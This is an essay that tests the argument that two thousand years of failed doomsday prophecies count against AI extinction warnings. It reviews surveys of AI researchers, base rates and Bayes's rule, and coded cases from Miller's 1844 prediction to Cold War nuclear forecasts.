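# Failed End-of-World Predictions as a Base Rate for AI Doom

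## Stating the argument and what it has to show

People have predicted the end of the world for more than two thousand years, and every prediction whose date has passed has failed. An end-of-world prediction is a public claim that humanity, civilisation or the present world order will end, and it matters which of the three the speaker means. Several writers now treat the long run of failures as a reason to disbelieve the newer warning that advanced AI will cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future ("AI doom"). This inference has more parts than its users generally spell out.

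### The argument in premises

John Mueller's blog post *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (18 September 2026) is a compact recent version of the argument. Mueller, a political scientist who has long argued that governments exaggerate threats, starts from the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade, and answers that such concerns are "hardly new". After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. Shortly after the Second World War, H. G. Wells thought the end of all life was near and unavoidable, the diplomat Joseph Grew thought war with the Soviet Union was certain, and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought the worst war was still to come. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau saw the world moving towards a nuclear war that nothing could prevent.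 In his 1982 best-seller *The Fate of the Earth*, Jonathan Schell told readers that they would soon have to choose between extinction and getting rid of nuclear weapons. The Cold War then ended almost without a shot. Mueller writes that alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and were left with AI when those fears subsided.

Mueller does not write the inference out in steps. A fair reconstruction runs:

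1. Over a long period, many people have publicly predicted that humanity, civilisation or the present world order was about to end.
2. Every such prediction that has come due has failed.
3. The claim that AI will bring doom is a prediction of the same kind.
4. If every past prediction of a kind has failed, a new one of that kind deserves a very low probability, unless strong evidence sets it apart.
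5. So, unless strong evidence sets it apart, AI doom deserves a very low probability.

Other writers emphasize different steps of the argument. In *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, an essay for the Washington think tank CSIS, James Lewis asserts the second premise outright, calling AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The economist Jeffrey Miron is more careful about the conclusion, writing in *Will AI Destroy the World?* that this time could be different, "but we would bet against it".

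Philosophers have done little to develop the argument from failed predictions. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say that scepticism about AI extinction has had hardly any rigorous academic treatment. They set out the premises of three popular sceptical arguments, but this argument is not one of them.

### What the warnings claim

How low is "very low"? That depends on what the people giving the warnings have said, and they have said several different things.

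The best-known statement of the argument is also the least specific. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. The statement gives no date or probability, so the passage of time cannot prove it false.

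The numbers come mostly from a survey of AI researchers that the research group AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 (AI Impacts, *FAQ*). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 round, in which 2,778 people who had published at leading venues took part. One question asked how probable it was that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version of the question gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses these figures as a comparison for a Harvard audience. In the journal version of the study, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending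 on the question's wording.

AI Impacts collected the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study. With three wordings of the question pooled, 51% of 1,489 researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. Only about a tenth of the 19,874 researchers invited replied. Staff of the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its names. In a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also reports, only 3% named existential risk as their main worry when asked an open question. The two findings are compatible, since a person can put the chance of extinction at 10% and still worry more about something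 else.

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Both statements appear in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Hubinger also called the risk from present models low, a caveat that Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* included but much of the coverage omitted. Two days later, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reported that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of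 extinction at 10% or more and called that figure "ridiculously high", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

Hardly any of these people say that doom will happen. Someone who gives it a 10% chance thinks it probably won't. So a critic who concludes from two thousand years of failed predictions that AI will probably not kill everyone agrees with Hubinger and the median surveyed researcher. To disagree with them, the critic has to show that the probability is well under 10%, closer to the 0.38% by the end of the century that a panel of proven forecasters and other experts gave in a study cited by The Irish Times.

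Mueller makes a related criticism of people who warn of catastrophe. Morgenthau said definitely that war was coming and so could be proved wrong, he argues, whereas today's alarmists can claim to have been 90 percent right if everyone is still alive in ten years. He is correct about any single forecast. Surviving the decade is certain if there was no risk and 90% likely if the risk was 10%, so survival is only weak evidence against the forecast. But if people had made thirty independent claims of a 10% risk, all of them accurate, the chance of surviving every one would be about 4% (0.9^30). Many past failures together can therefore count against claims stated as probabilities, but only if the old claims gave comparable probabilities, which Morgenthau's did not, and did not all depend on the same danger.

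### Base rates, priors and Bayes's rule

A base rate is the share of cases in a reference class in which the event happened. The reference class is the set of past cases that someone considers relevantly similar to the case being judged. A prior is the probability a person gives to a claim before considering the evidence at hand, and a base rate is a reasonable basis for one.

Suppose the records of an office building cover 50 fire alarms, one of which was a real fire. The base rate is 1 in 50, so when the alarm next rings the prior odds of a fire are 1 to 49. Then a clerk smells smoke. Say that people smell smoke in 70% of real fires and during 2% of false alarms. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false, which here is 0.70 / 0.02 = 35. Bayes's rule in odds form is

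posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

and it gives 1/49 × 35 = 5/7, a probability of 5 in 12 or about 42%. An alarm system that was wrong 49 times out of 50 is now worth leaving the building for.

The clerk could have picked another class from the same records, such as alarms on the kitchen floor or alarms outside the hours of the weekly test. Either would have given a different base rate, and Bayes's rule does not determine which class to use.

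Now suppose that none of the 50 alarms was a fire. The raw base rate is zero, so the prior odds are zero, and they stay zero whether multiplied by 35 or by a million. The rule would return no fire even if the clerk could see the curtains burning. Nobody would accept that, so a record of no fires in 50 alarms must imply a small positive probability, which depends on the number of alarms and on what one assumed before the first. The same applies to end-of-world predictions, which have all failed. Getting from "it has never happened" to "the chance is under 1%" therefore requires a calculation.

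### Two readings of the same failures

Mueller writes that Morgenthau's certainty "undercut his credibility" as the years went by. In the same post, he writes that the international system Morgenthau thought doomed has proved "quite stable". Most versions of the argument fail to separate the claim about the forecaster from the claim about the world, though these are different arguments that need different data.

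The first way to read the failures is as a record of the warners, which suggests that people who predict doom are unreliable and should be discounted. Ball (2026) argues this way in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, complaining that people who work in AI have mostly been wrong in their predictions and that working in the industry makes them less reliable as commentators. The warning itself is then the evidence, and its worth is a likelihood ratio, which is how often such people raise the alarm when the danger is real divided by how often they raise it when there is none. A list of groundless warnings bears only on the second figure. Estimating the first requires a list of dangers that did arrive and a count of how often comparable people saw them coming. One also needs to say who is comparable, since we can learn little about an engineer's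 forecasts from a street preacher's.

On this reading, even a terrible record of warnings cannot push the listener's probability of danger below their prior. If people warn just as often whether or not there is a danger, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a warning leaves the listener's probability where it was.

To support the stronger conclusion, the critic needs the record of past hazards to show that the world is hard to destroy. That depends on how often and for how long humanity lived with something that could have ended it, and on how close the danger came. The predictions themselves matter much less. A nuclear near-accident adds a good deal to this record even if nobody predicted it. Failed dates calculated from scripture add nothing, however many there are, because there was no hazard for the world to withstand.

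Lewis's essay for CSIS shows how easily the readings are confused. Lewis dismisses every panic in the series as wrong, but grants that nuclear war posed a "real existential threat". The people who foretold nuclear war in the Cold War count as failed predictors in a record of the warners, but a record of the hazards would show decades of exposure to a danger that Lewis himself thinks was real. Mueller has a similar problem. He quotes with approval a *New York Times* editorial saying that society can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to. If restraint is why the world is still here, then part of the credit may belong to people who frightened others into it, and the absence of catastrophe is a poor reason for ignoring their successors. Perhaps the restraint would have come anyway, but that has to be settled case by case.

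### Alexander's objection

The best-known attack on the argument is a 2024 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Alexander was responding to a popular online thread about old fears of coffee, which he nicknamed the "coffeepocalypse". The argument there was that people once worried about coffee and coffee turned out fine, so AI will be fine too. Alexander answers that one groundless worry, picked because it was groundless, is not a fair sample of worries, and that people have sometimes worried and been right. He compares the reasoning to concluding that AI must be a fish because a fool once denied that halibut were fish.

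Alexander then looks for a better argument behind this one. One possibility is that most technologies turn out to be safe, but he notes that people say the same about overpopulation and global cooling, which are not technologies. Another is that the world has never ended, so people who predict doom have a very bad record. Alexander replies that the usual examples predicted a great many deaths rather than everyone's, and that forecasts of mass death have sometimes come true. He mentions the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS.

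Alexander then applies the same criticism to an argument from his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Alexander had enjoyed this as a lesson in humility about what AI could become, but he sees that it has the same form as the coffee story. As an existence proof, either anecdote refutes only people who claim complete certainty, and few do. Either might instead remind readers of many other cases, such as the moral panics over marijuana and video games. But readers can just as easily recall tobacco, leaded petrol and OxyContin, where people worried too little. To use the heuristic honestly, someone would have to show that false panics outnumber ignored dangers. Alexander thinks that nobody has done this and that it may be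 impossible in principle.

In his last attempt to make sense of the argument, Alexander treats the coffee story as one modest piece of evidence among many. He compares it to arguing that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks count for a little if the person arguing this came across the fact by chance, but for almost nothing if they went looking for points in Russia's favour, since Russia was bound to be ahead in at least one of a hundred aspects of war. The coffee story would likewise count for a little if it came from an unbiased survey of past worries, though not for much beside direct evidence about the danger in question. Alexander says he still does not understand what people who use the argument are thinking, and asks readers to tell him when he does the same thing himself.

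This is decisive against the coffee thread but less so against Mueller, because Alexander passes too quickly over the one version of the argument that could work. If the class contains only predictions that humanity or civilisation will end, the Black Death and AIDS are not counterexamples, and the record of failure is unbroken. Counting public, dated predictions would be laborious but is possible in principle.

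### What the argument has to supply

The first step is to compile a fair list. This requires setting the rule for inclusion before looking at how each case turned out, then including every case that meets it, even the embarrassing ones. Mueller was looking for failures when he compiled the list of them in his post, so the tank example applies to it directly.

Each case then needs to be coded honestly for what was supposed to end, by when, how confidently, and on what condition. Grew predicted a war with the Soviet Union, not the end of humanity. Schell presented a choice rather than a prediction. Even the coffee story fails here because, as Alexander adds in a footnote, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and to some extent the coffee houses did. Recent forecasts also get misreported. Hubinger's 10% was for the next decade and Coxon's date was the end of this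 one, yet the summary at the head of the Los Angeles Times article attaches the 10% to "this decade", and The Irish Times attributes both the probability and the early date to one whistleblower. Since these errors appeared within a month of the forecast, coders should not trust a second-hand account of one from the 1840s.

After the cases are coded, the next step is to calculate a probability from a record that contains only zeros. The result must be low enough to challenge an estimate of 10% over the same period. The record of the people who issued warnings and the record of the hazards need separate calculations.

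The last requirement is a reason for putting AI in the class at all, and critics have offered least here. Even a *New York Times* essay that places Coxon at the end of a line of apocalyptic panics, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* renders in Romanian, allows that some of them will prove more far-sighted than others. The people warning about AI have also made the comparison hard to settle. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) quotes Coxon's admission that it is "very difficult to convey specific scenarios", and a listener who cannot judge the mechanism has some excuse for relying on the track record of similar claims. That record depends on which claims count as similar. Including religious prophecy provides many cases, but few look much like a forecast about a machine. Warnings by scientists about their own inventions would be a much closer match, though there might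 be only a handful of them.

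## Collecting the cases: religious end-time predictions

Most of the expired predictions on record come from religious movements. A prediction has expired once its stated date has passed, so anyone can score it. These movements were usually millenarian, meaning they expected that God would soon transform the whole world and that a chosen group would survive. Some of the dates came from visions, but several of the best-known ones came from long calculation. The easiest calculation to check is that of William Miller, a farmer and Baptist lay preacher in upstate New York.

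### Miller's arithmetic

Miller started from a verse in the Book of Daniel (8:14) in which "the sanctuary" is to be cleansed after 2,300 days. He took the sanctuary to be the earth, and its cleansing to be a purification by fire when Christ returned. Ask Adventist Friend's *William Miller* describes this as a common reading among Christians of his time. He also read each prophetic day as a year, citing Numbers 14:34 and Ezekiel 4:6, which equate the two. To find when the 2,300 years began, he turned to the next chapter of Daniel, which describes "seventy weeks" that begin with a decree to rebuild Jerusalem. Seventy weeks are 490 days, which he read as 490 years, and he assumed that both periods began together.

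*The Prophetic Faith of Our Fathers, vol. 4*, a history by the Adventist scholar LeRoy Froom, reconstructs the sums. Miller believed that the 490 years ended with the crucifixion, which the margins of King James Bibles dated to AD 33. So he subtracted:

490 − 33 = 457

The count therefore began in 457 BC, and the same margins gave that year for the seventh year of the Persian king Artaxerxes, when the decree went out. A second subtraction gave the end:

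2,300 − 457 = 1843

Miller also reached 1843 by treating the 1,335 days in Daniel 12 as years and counting from AD 508. The agreement must have looked like confirmation, but he may have picked 508 because it fitted. He put the two calculations together in a letter of August 1831, nine years after he had first written that Christ would come "on, or before 1843".

The main sum is off by one year because there is no year zero, and 1 BC is followed directly by AD 1. A count of N years from the year B BC therefore ends in AD N − B + 1, which puts the end of the 2,300 years from 457 BC in AD 1844 (2,300 − 457 + 1). Miller's colleagues Apollos Hale and Sylvester Bliss were among those who made the correction, according to CRC Bermuda's *Seventh Month Movement*. Froom notes that the chronologist William Hales, on whom the Millerites relied, had explained the same error and then made it himself in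 the same book.

The correction also changes Miller's first sum, because 490 years from 457 BC end in AD 34, not AD 33. If Miller had instead treated AD 33 as his fixed point, the other 1,810 of the 2,300 years would still have taken him to 1843. The Millerites could not choose between the two starting dates by arithmetic alone. To get 1844, they had to keep 457 BC and give up the idea that the crucifixion closed the 490 years. The leaders of the final campaign moved the crucifixion to AD 31, in the middle of the last "week" of seven years.

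### 22 October 1844

Miller first predicted that Christ would return between 21 March 1843 and 21 March 1844, a range he based on a Jewish year that ran from spring to spring. When that period ended, he changed the date to 18 April, according to Patheos' *The Great Disappointment of William Miller*. That date also passed, and Miller admitted his error.

The predictions had become more exact with each failure, and one of Miller's followers, Samuel Snow, then produced the date that made the movement famous. Christianity Today's *William Miller* (2008) describes how the believers found a "tarrying time" in a verse of Habakkuk that tells the faithful to wait if the vision is slow to arrive. Snow took the day itself from the ancient Jewish calendar. The high priest cleansed the sanctuary on the Day of Atonement, the tenth day of the seventh month, so Christ would presumably cleanse the earth on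 that day. The Millerites followed the calendar of the Karaites, a Jewish sect, which put the day on 22 October 1844, about a month later than the ordinary Jewish calendar did. Miller accepted the date only shortly before it arrived.

On the day, thousands of Americans left their homes for what they believed was the last time. Many had given away or abandoned their property, and some had let their crops rot, according to American Heritage's *The Trumpeter Of Doomsday* (2025). They gathered in meetinghouses and tabernacles to watch the world end, but Christ did not appear. Later stories put them on hilltops in white "ascension robes", for which historians have found little contemporary evidence.

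Most followers were completely disillusioned, and many turned on Miller. He died in 1849 "a discredited, almost forgotten man", according to Christian History Institute's *American Adventism*. The morning after the predicted day, a farmer named Hiram Edson concluded that the sanctuary was in heaven, and that Christ had begun to cleanse it there the day before. The Seventh-day Adventist Church grew out of the small group that accepted this explanation, and it now has more than 20 million members.

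### Other cases, from Phrygia to TikTok

The following cases show a range of methods. They are a selection, so nobody should calculate a rate from them.

The Montanists appeared in the later second century in Phrygia, now part of western Turkey. Their prophets, Montanus and two women named Priscilla and Maximilla, spoke in trances, and followers expected the heavenly Jerusalem to descend near the village of Pepuza. They set no date, but Maximilla foretold wars and said that there would be no more prophecy after her, only the end. The church historian Eusebius quotes an opponent who replied that more than thirteen years had passed since her death without a war, general or local. This must be one of the earliest attempts to check an end-time prediction against events. The movement nonetheless spread to North Africa, where it won over the theologian Tertullian, and lasted into the sixth century.

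Joachim of Fiore, a Calabrian abbot who died in 1202, divided history into the ages of the Father, the Son and the Holy Spirit. The Gospel of Matthew counts 42 generations from Abraham to Christ. If the second age also had 42 generations, of thirty years each, it would last 1,260 years, which matches the 1,260 days in the Book of Revelation. Joachim was wary of naming a year, but some Franciscans who read him expected the existing order of the church to end in 1260. Flagellants marched through Italian cities that year. The chronicler Salimbene wrote that he dropped the doctrine once 1260 had passed and would from then on believe only what he saw.

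The prediction of a flood in 1524 was based on astrology. An almanac that Johannes Stöffler and Jakob Pflaum published in 1499 listed twenty planetary conjunctions for February 1524, sixteen of them in a watery sign, and forecast great changes in the world. Others turned this into a prediction of a second Deluge. More than fifty authors wrote about it, some to spread the prediction and some to calm people down. The planets met in Pisces as calculated, but there was no deluge. When peasants rose across Germany later that year, some people decided that the conjunctions had foretold the uprising.

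In February 1534, radical Anabaptists took control of Münster in Westphalia and declared it the New Jerusalem. Several thousand people gathered there or stayed. Their prophet, Jan Matthys, announced that the end would come at Easter. On Easter Sunday he rode out with a handful of men against the bishop's besieging troops, who killed him. His successor, Jan of Leiden, had himself proclaimed king and held the city until June 1535. The bishop's men then executed the leaders and hung their bodies in cages from a church tower.

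Charles Taze Russell, whose followers became the Jehovah's Witnesses, applied Miller's method to a different verse. He read the "seven times" of Daniel 4 as seven years of 360 days, or 2,520 days, each standing for a year, and counted from 606 BC, his date for the fall of Jerusalem. He arrived at 1914 because, like Miller, he overlooked that there is no year zero. His organisation, the Watch Tower Society, later noticed the error and moved the starting point to 607 BC, which left the end date unchanged. Russell had expected human governments to fall by 1914. A world war broke out instead, and the Witnesses now teach that Christ began to reign invisibly in heaven that year. Russell's successor, Joseph Rutherford, predicted that Abraham, Isaac and Jacob would rise from the dead in 1925. The Society's publications later calculated that 6,000 years of human history would end in autumn 1975, when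 it had about two million active members. They did not promise Armageddon that year, but many Witnesses concluded that it would come.

Harold Camping, a former engineer who ran the Family Radio network in California, first suggested that the world would end in September 1994. He later dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC and put the end 7,000 years after it, in 2011 (7,000 − 4,990 + 1, because there was no year zero). He predicted that God would take the saved up to heaven on 21 May (the "rapture") and destroy the universe on 21 October. The network and its listeners paid for thousands of billboards advertising the prediction. When nothing visible happened in May, Camping said that an invisible judgement had begun. In March 2012, after the October date had also failed, he told his listeners that setting a date had been sinful.

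The 2012 prediction had no prophet or organisation behind it. A cycle of 1,872,000 days in the Maya Long Count calendar ended on 21 December 2012, and New Age writers claimed that the world would end that day. No known Maya text contains this prediction. Others added that a hidden planet, Nibiru, was on a collision course with Earth, but astronomers pointed out that such a planet would already be visible to the naked eye. Even so, in an Ipsos poll across some twenty countries in spring 2012, about one person in ten thought that the calendar might mark the end of the world.

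In the latest case in this selection, Joshua Mhlakela, a South African, said in an online interview that Jesus would return on 23 or 24 September 2025, at the Jewish new year. He said Jesus had told him this in a vision. TikTok users spread the date, and a few said they had sold their cars or left their jobs. After the prediction failed, Mhlakela moved the date to early October, saying he had used the wrong calendar.

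### The terrors of the year 1000

This selection leaves out the famous panic over the approach of the year 1000 because historians disagree about whether it happened. In the nineteenth century, Jules Michelet and others described a Europe paralysed by dread, but later scholars could not find the panic in the documents. People went on founding monasteries and making contracts, and many of them probably did not know the year in the Christian calendar. The story relies most on the chronicle of the monk Rodulfus Glaber, who wrote a generation later. In 1901 the American historian George Lincoln Burr called the panic a legend.

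Since the late 1980s, Johannes Fried and Richard Landes have argued that the sceptics went too far. The abbot Abbo of Fleury recalled hearing, as a young man, a preacher in Paris announce that Antichrist would come when the thousand years were complete. Landes adds that the clergy who wrote the records disapproved of such talk and had reason to leave it out. Sylvain Gouguenheim answered in 1999 with a book on the "false terrors". Abbo's testimony is good evidence that someone made the prediction but poor evidence that people across Europe believed it. A careful list would therefore include the preacher's prediction, but would include widespread terror only if a contemporary source supports it.

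### What groups do after the date passes

The sociologist Joseph Zygmunt identified three ways groups adapt to failed prophecies. They can admit a mistake in the date and set another, blame someone for interfering with God's timetable, or claim that the prophecy came true, at least in part. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, argued that most groups end up claiming fulfilment. They usually do this through what he calls spiritualisation, in which believers reinterpret the visible event they had expected as an invisible one that took place on time. Edson's heavenly sanctuary is an example.

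A less familiar case is the Universal Link, a network of spiritualist groups that began in England in 1961. A visionary named Richard Grave reported that a Christ-like figure would reveal himself "through the medium of nuclear evolution" by Christmas morning 1967. Members expected something spectacular and atomic. When nothing happened, a member named Nellie Cain suggested that people should have looked for the inner meaning of the words. A year later she was describing a great cosmic release of energy already under way, a claim that nobody could have shown to be false.

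Recalculating the date is riskier, as the followers of the English prophet Joanna Southcott found. In 1814, at age 64, Southcott announced that she would bear a holy child named Shiloh, and several doctors confirmed the pregnancy. The pregnancy was false, and she died within weeks of its end. Her follower George Turner explained that Shiloh had gone straight from the womb to heaven, and most of the believers stayed. Turner then predicted that the child would return in 1820. When that prediction failed, he lost his standing, and John Wroe took over as leader and postponed Shiloh's return indefinitely.

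Spiritualising failed prophecies and recalculating their dates both affect the count. Anyone who scores a spiritualised prophecy by its later meaning will never find a failure, so the only fair text to score is the one believers had before the date. Recalculation can make the count too high. The predictions for March, April and October 1844 all depend on Miller's reading of one verse, so counting them as three separate failures exaggerates how much evidence there is.

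Many groups simply dissolve. How many is in dispute, and the dispute centres on one book.

### *When Prophecy Fails* and its critics

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife in Oak Park near Chicago, announced that beings from space had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue believers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined her circle under cover, along with several paid observers, to test whether believers would react to a failed prophecy by trying harder to convert others. They expected this to happen provided that the believers were deeply convinced, had taken steps that were hard to undo, held a belief specific enough for events to refute, recognised that events had refuted it, and had fellow believers around them. They reasoned that failure produces an unpleasant conflict between belief and fact, which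 Festinger called cognitive dissonance, and that new converts ease it.

Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) reports that the group shunned publicity before the date. After a night of waiting for saucers that did not come, Martin received a message that the little group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. This explanation treats the disaster as averted, as at Nineveh in the story of Jonah. According to the book, the believers then rang the newspapers, and on Christmas Eve they sang carols outside and waited again. The book became a classic, and many people still cite it to show that failure only makes doomsday believers more fervent.

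Scholars of religion had doubts early on. Melton pointed out that *When Prophecy Fails* describes the Millerites as virtually disappearing by the spring of 1845, although there were still several million of them when he wrote. Dawson (1999) repeated the complaint that many of Martin's few followers were undercover social scientists. *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (Kelly 2025), the most damaging critique, uses newly unsealed papers of Festinger's to argue that the book's central claims are untrue.

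The book's argument depends on the group having done little recruiting before 21 December, but Kelly shows that it did a good deal. Martin's chief supporter, the physician Charles Laughead, sent out an announcement that the magazine *Roundhouse* printed in September 1954, though according to the book nobody printed it. The group was planning a book of its own, and the researchers' notes describe a "vigorous attempt" to win over some teenage visitors. The researchers also judged similar events by different standards. Martin instructed a salesman of cemetery plots for more than an hour in early December, which they treated as a period of minimal recruiting. When an air force sergeant received an hour and a half of instruction on 18 December, they cited it as evidence of a recruiting drive.

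The researchers also interfered. Martin regarded Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". When the saucers did not arrive, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead followed and made an emotional speech about how he could not let himself doubt, which Riecken took as confirmation of the theory. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Festinger noted that Martin "brightened up fantastically" and started writing, which produced the message about the cancelled flood. So the best evidence that belief survived the failure came after a researcher had pushed for it.

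The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told the editor of a UFO magazine that she had not really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. She went on channelling messages for decades as "Sister Thedra". Her followers compiled 24 volumes of her teachings, but these contain no description or defence of the 1954 prophecy.

Kelly overstates some of this. Laughead suggested afterwards that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly treats this as backtracking, but it is also a clear example of Melton's spiritualisation, and Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. The archive is also stronger evidence of interference than of Kelly's further charge that the authors knew their conclusions were false. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas calls the focus on recruiting narrow and says that Kelly should have paid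 more attention to how the leaders' commitment to UFOs deepened. Kelly had already argued in the paper that, by the authors' own standard, only belief in Martin's particular prophecy counts. That is a fair test of the book, but the Laugheads were waiting for another saucer in May 1955, on the word of a different psychic, which matters for the track record of people who issue such warnings.

QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a *Psychology Today* column by the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends cognitive dissonance theory against a *New Yorker* article that drew on the same controversy. They say that thousands of experiments support the theory, and that it never implied belief always grows after a failure or stays stronger permanently. In one 1975 study, Christians who accepted a text denying that Jesus was the son of God later professed stronger belief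 in his divinity. This defense may well succeed for cognitive dissonance as a theory of individual psychology, but it offers little evidence about what happens to a movement in the year after its predicted date.

Kelly takes up that question in a companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (Kelly, 2025). Melton had written that tests "tend to strengthen, not destroy, religious groups". Dawson, who found seventeen further studies covering at least twelve groups, likewise concluded that many survive. Kelly replies that this literature has survivorship bias, since scholars rarely study a group that disbands within weeks. He finds that even among the groups scholars did study, the most common outcome was the end of the group. Of Melton's five examples of survivors, two fell apart at once, one lost many members, and the fate of another cannot be verified. Dawson counted a Canadian group as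 a survivor although it was defunct according to his own source. Kelly also finds that groups do better when their prophecy rests on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible than on a leader's private revelations, which fits the Adventists and the Jehovah's Witnesses.

Kelly also cites field studies of Pentecostals, a Baha'i sect and Jehovah's Witnesses, including Dutch Witnesses after 1975. None found the surge of recruiting that Festinger's team predicted. Jane Hardyck and Marcia Braden reported in 1962 that the Pentecostals were still convinced when they came out of their fallout shelters after 42 days, even though they did not look for converts.

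Kelly is probably right that collapse is common, but a dozen or so groups that happened to attract researchers are not enough to estimate its rate reliably. If collapse is common, a long series of failed dates comes mostly from different people making similar mistakes. The Watch Tower Society and Camping fit the description of one stubborn group repeating its own mistakes much better than the other cases do.

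### How to code the cases

Religious cases need entries for where the claim came from and whether any natural evidence was relevant to it, in addition to the date and what was supposed to end. "Natural evidence" means observations that an outsider could check without sharing the faith.

| Case | Source of the claim | Fixed date | What was to end | Natural evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montanists | Prophets' trances | None | Present world order | None |
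| Joachim's followers | Generations and days in the Bible | 1260 | Present world order (the church) | None |
| Astrologers' flood | Planetary conjunctions | February 1524 | Civilisation; humanity in some versions | Real conjunctions, with no causal link to floods |
| Münster | A prophet's revelation | Easter 1534 | Present world order | None |
| Miller | Chronology from Daniel | 22 October 1844, after earlier dates | Humanity, apart from the saved | None |
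| Watch Tower | Bible chronology | 1914, 1925; 1975 with hedges | Present world order | None |
| Dorothy Martin | Messages from space | 21 December 1954 | Civilisation, at least in North America | None |
| Camping | Bible chronology | September 1994; 21 May and 21 October 2011 | Humanity, apart from the saved | None |
| Maya date | A calendar cycle, reinterpreted by modern writers | 21 December 2012 | Varied by author | An alleged planet that astronomers ruled out |
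| Mhlakela | A vision | 23–24 September 2025, then October | Present world order | None |

A count of expired predictions should exclude the Montanists because they set no date. The Watch Tower Society hedged its statements about 1975, so its entry should note that members were more confident about the date than the Society was in print.

The last column is the most useful for the argument about AI. In eight of the ten rows, an outsider could examine only a text or a prophet's word. The other two predictions referred to the physical world, so a sceptic could find better evidence against them than the record of earlier prophets. In 2012, looking at the sky was enough to show that the prediction was wrong.

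## Collecting the cases: Cold War predictions of nuclear war and extinction

Predictions that nuclear weapons would end civilisation resemble warnings about AI much more closely than Miller's do, because educated people were reasoning about a real technology. After August 1945 anyone could find out what a single bomb had done to Hiroshima, and by the mid-1960s two governments held tens of thousands of warheads between them. Few of these predictions, when read in full, are confident forecasts that failed, although critics usually quote them that way.

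### What the forecasters said

H. G. Wells usually comes first in lists of nuclear doom predictions, though he fits them badly. In *Mind at the End of Its Tether* (1945), written when he was ill and near death, he announced that "the end of everything we call life is close at hand", by which he meant that the human species was finished. He sounded certain, but he gave no date, and his argument hardly involves the bomb. He thought the universe had turned against life in some way he could not explain.

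In *Unpopular Essays* (1950), the philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that one of three things would have happened by the end of the century, "unless something quite unforeseeable occurs". Human life would have ended, a catastrophic loss of population would have returned the survivors to barbarism, or a single government would hold all the major weapons of war. None of these had happened by the end of 2000, so the prediction failed. His exception for unforeseeable events does not apply, because the outcome was a long stand-off between armed rivals that had already begun when he wrote.

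Russell's better-known argument compares living with nuclear weapons to walking a tightrope. We can reasonably expect a man to stay on the rope for ten minutes, but not for two hundred years. With an independent 1% risk of nuclear war each year, the chance of avoiding one is 90% over ten years but only 13% over two hundred (0.99^200). But the argument holds only if the risk doesn't fall much over time. If it starts at 1% a year and halves every decade, the chance of never having a nuclear war is about 82%. Nobody can score Russell's comparison yet, because it includes no annual figure and his two hundred years won't end for more than a century.

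The British novelist C. P. Snow, who had trained as a chemist, put a deadline on similar reasoning. In *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*, an address he gave in December 1960, he argued that if enough states made enough bombs, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". He then said, "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off," and called this a certainty. His prediction was conditional on the powers reaching no agreement on tests, the arms race accelerating and other countries joining in, but people tend to quote it without that condition. If governments instead accepted limits, beginning with a test ban as a token, Snow thought the world would face only "a finite risk".

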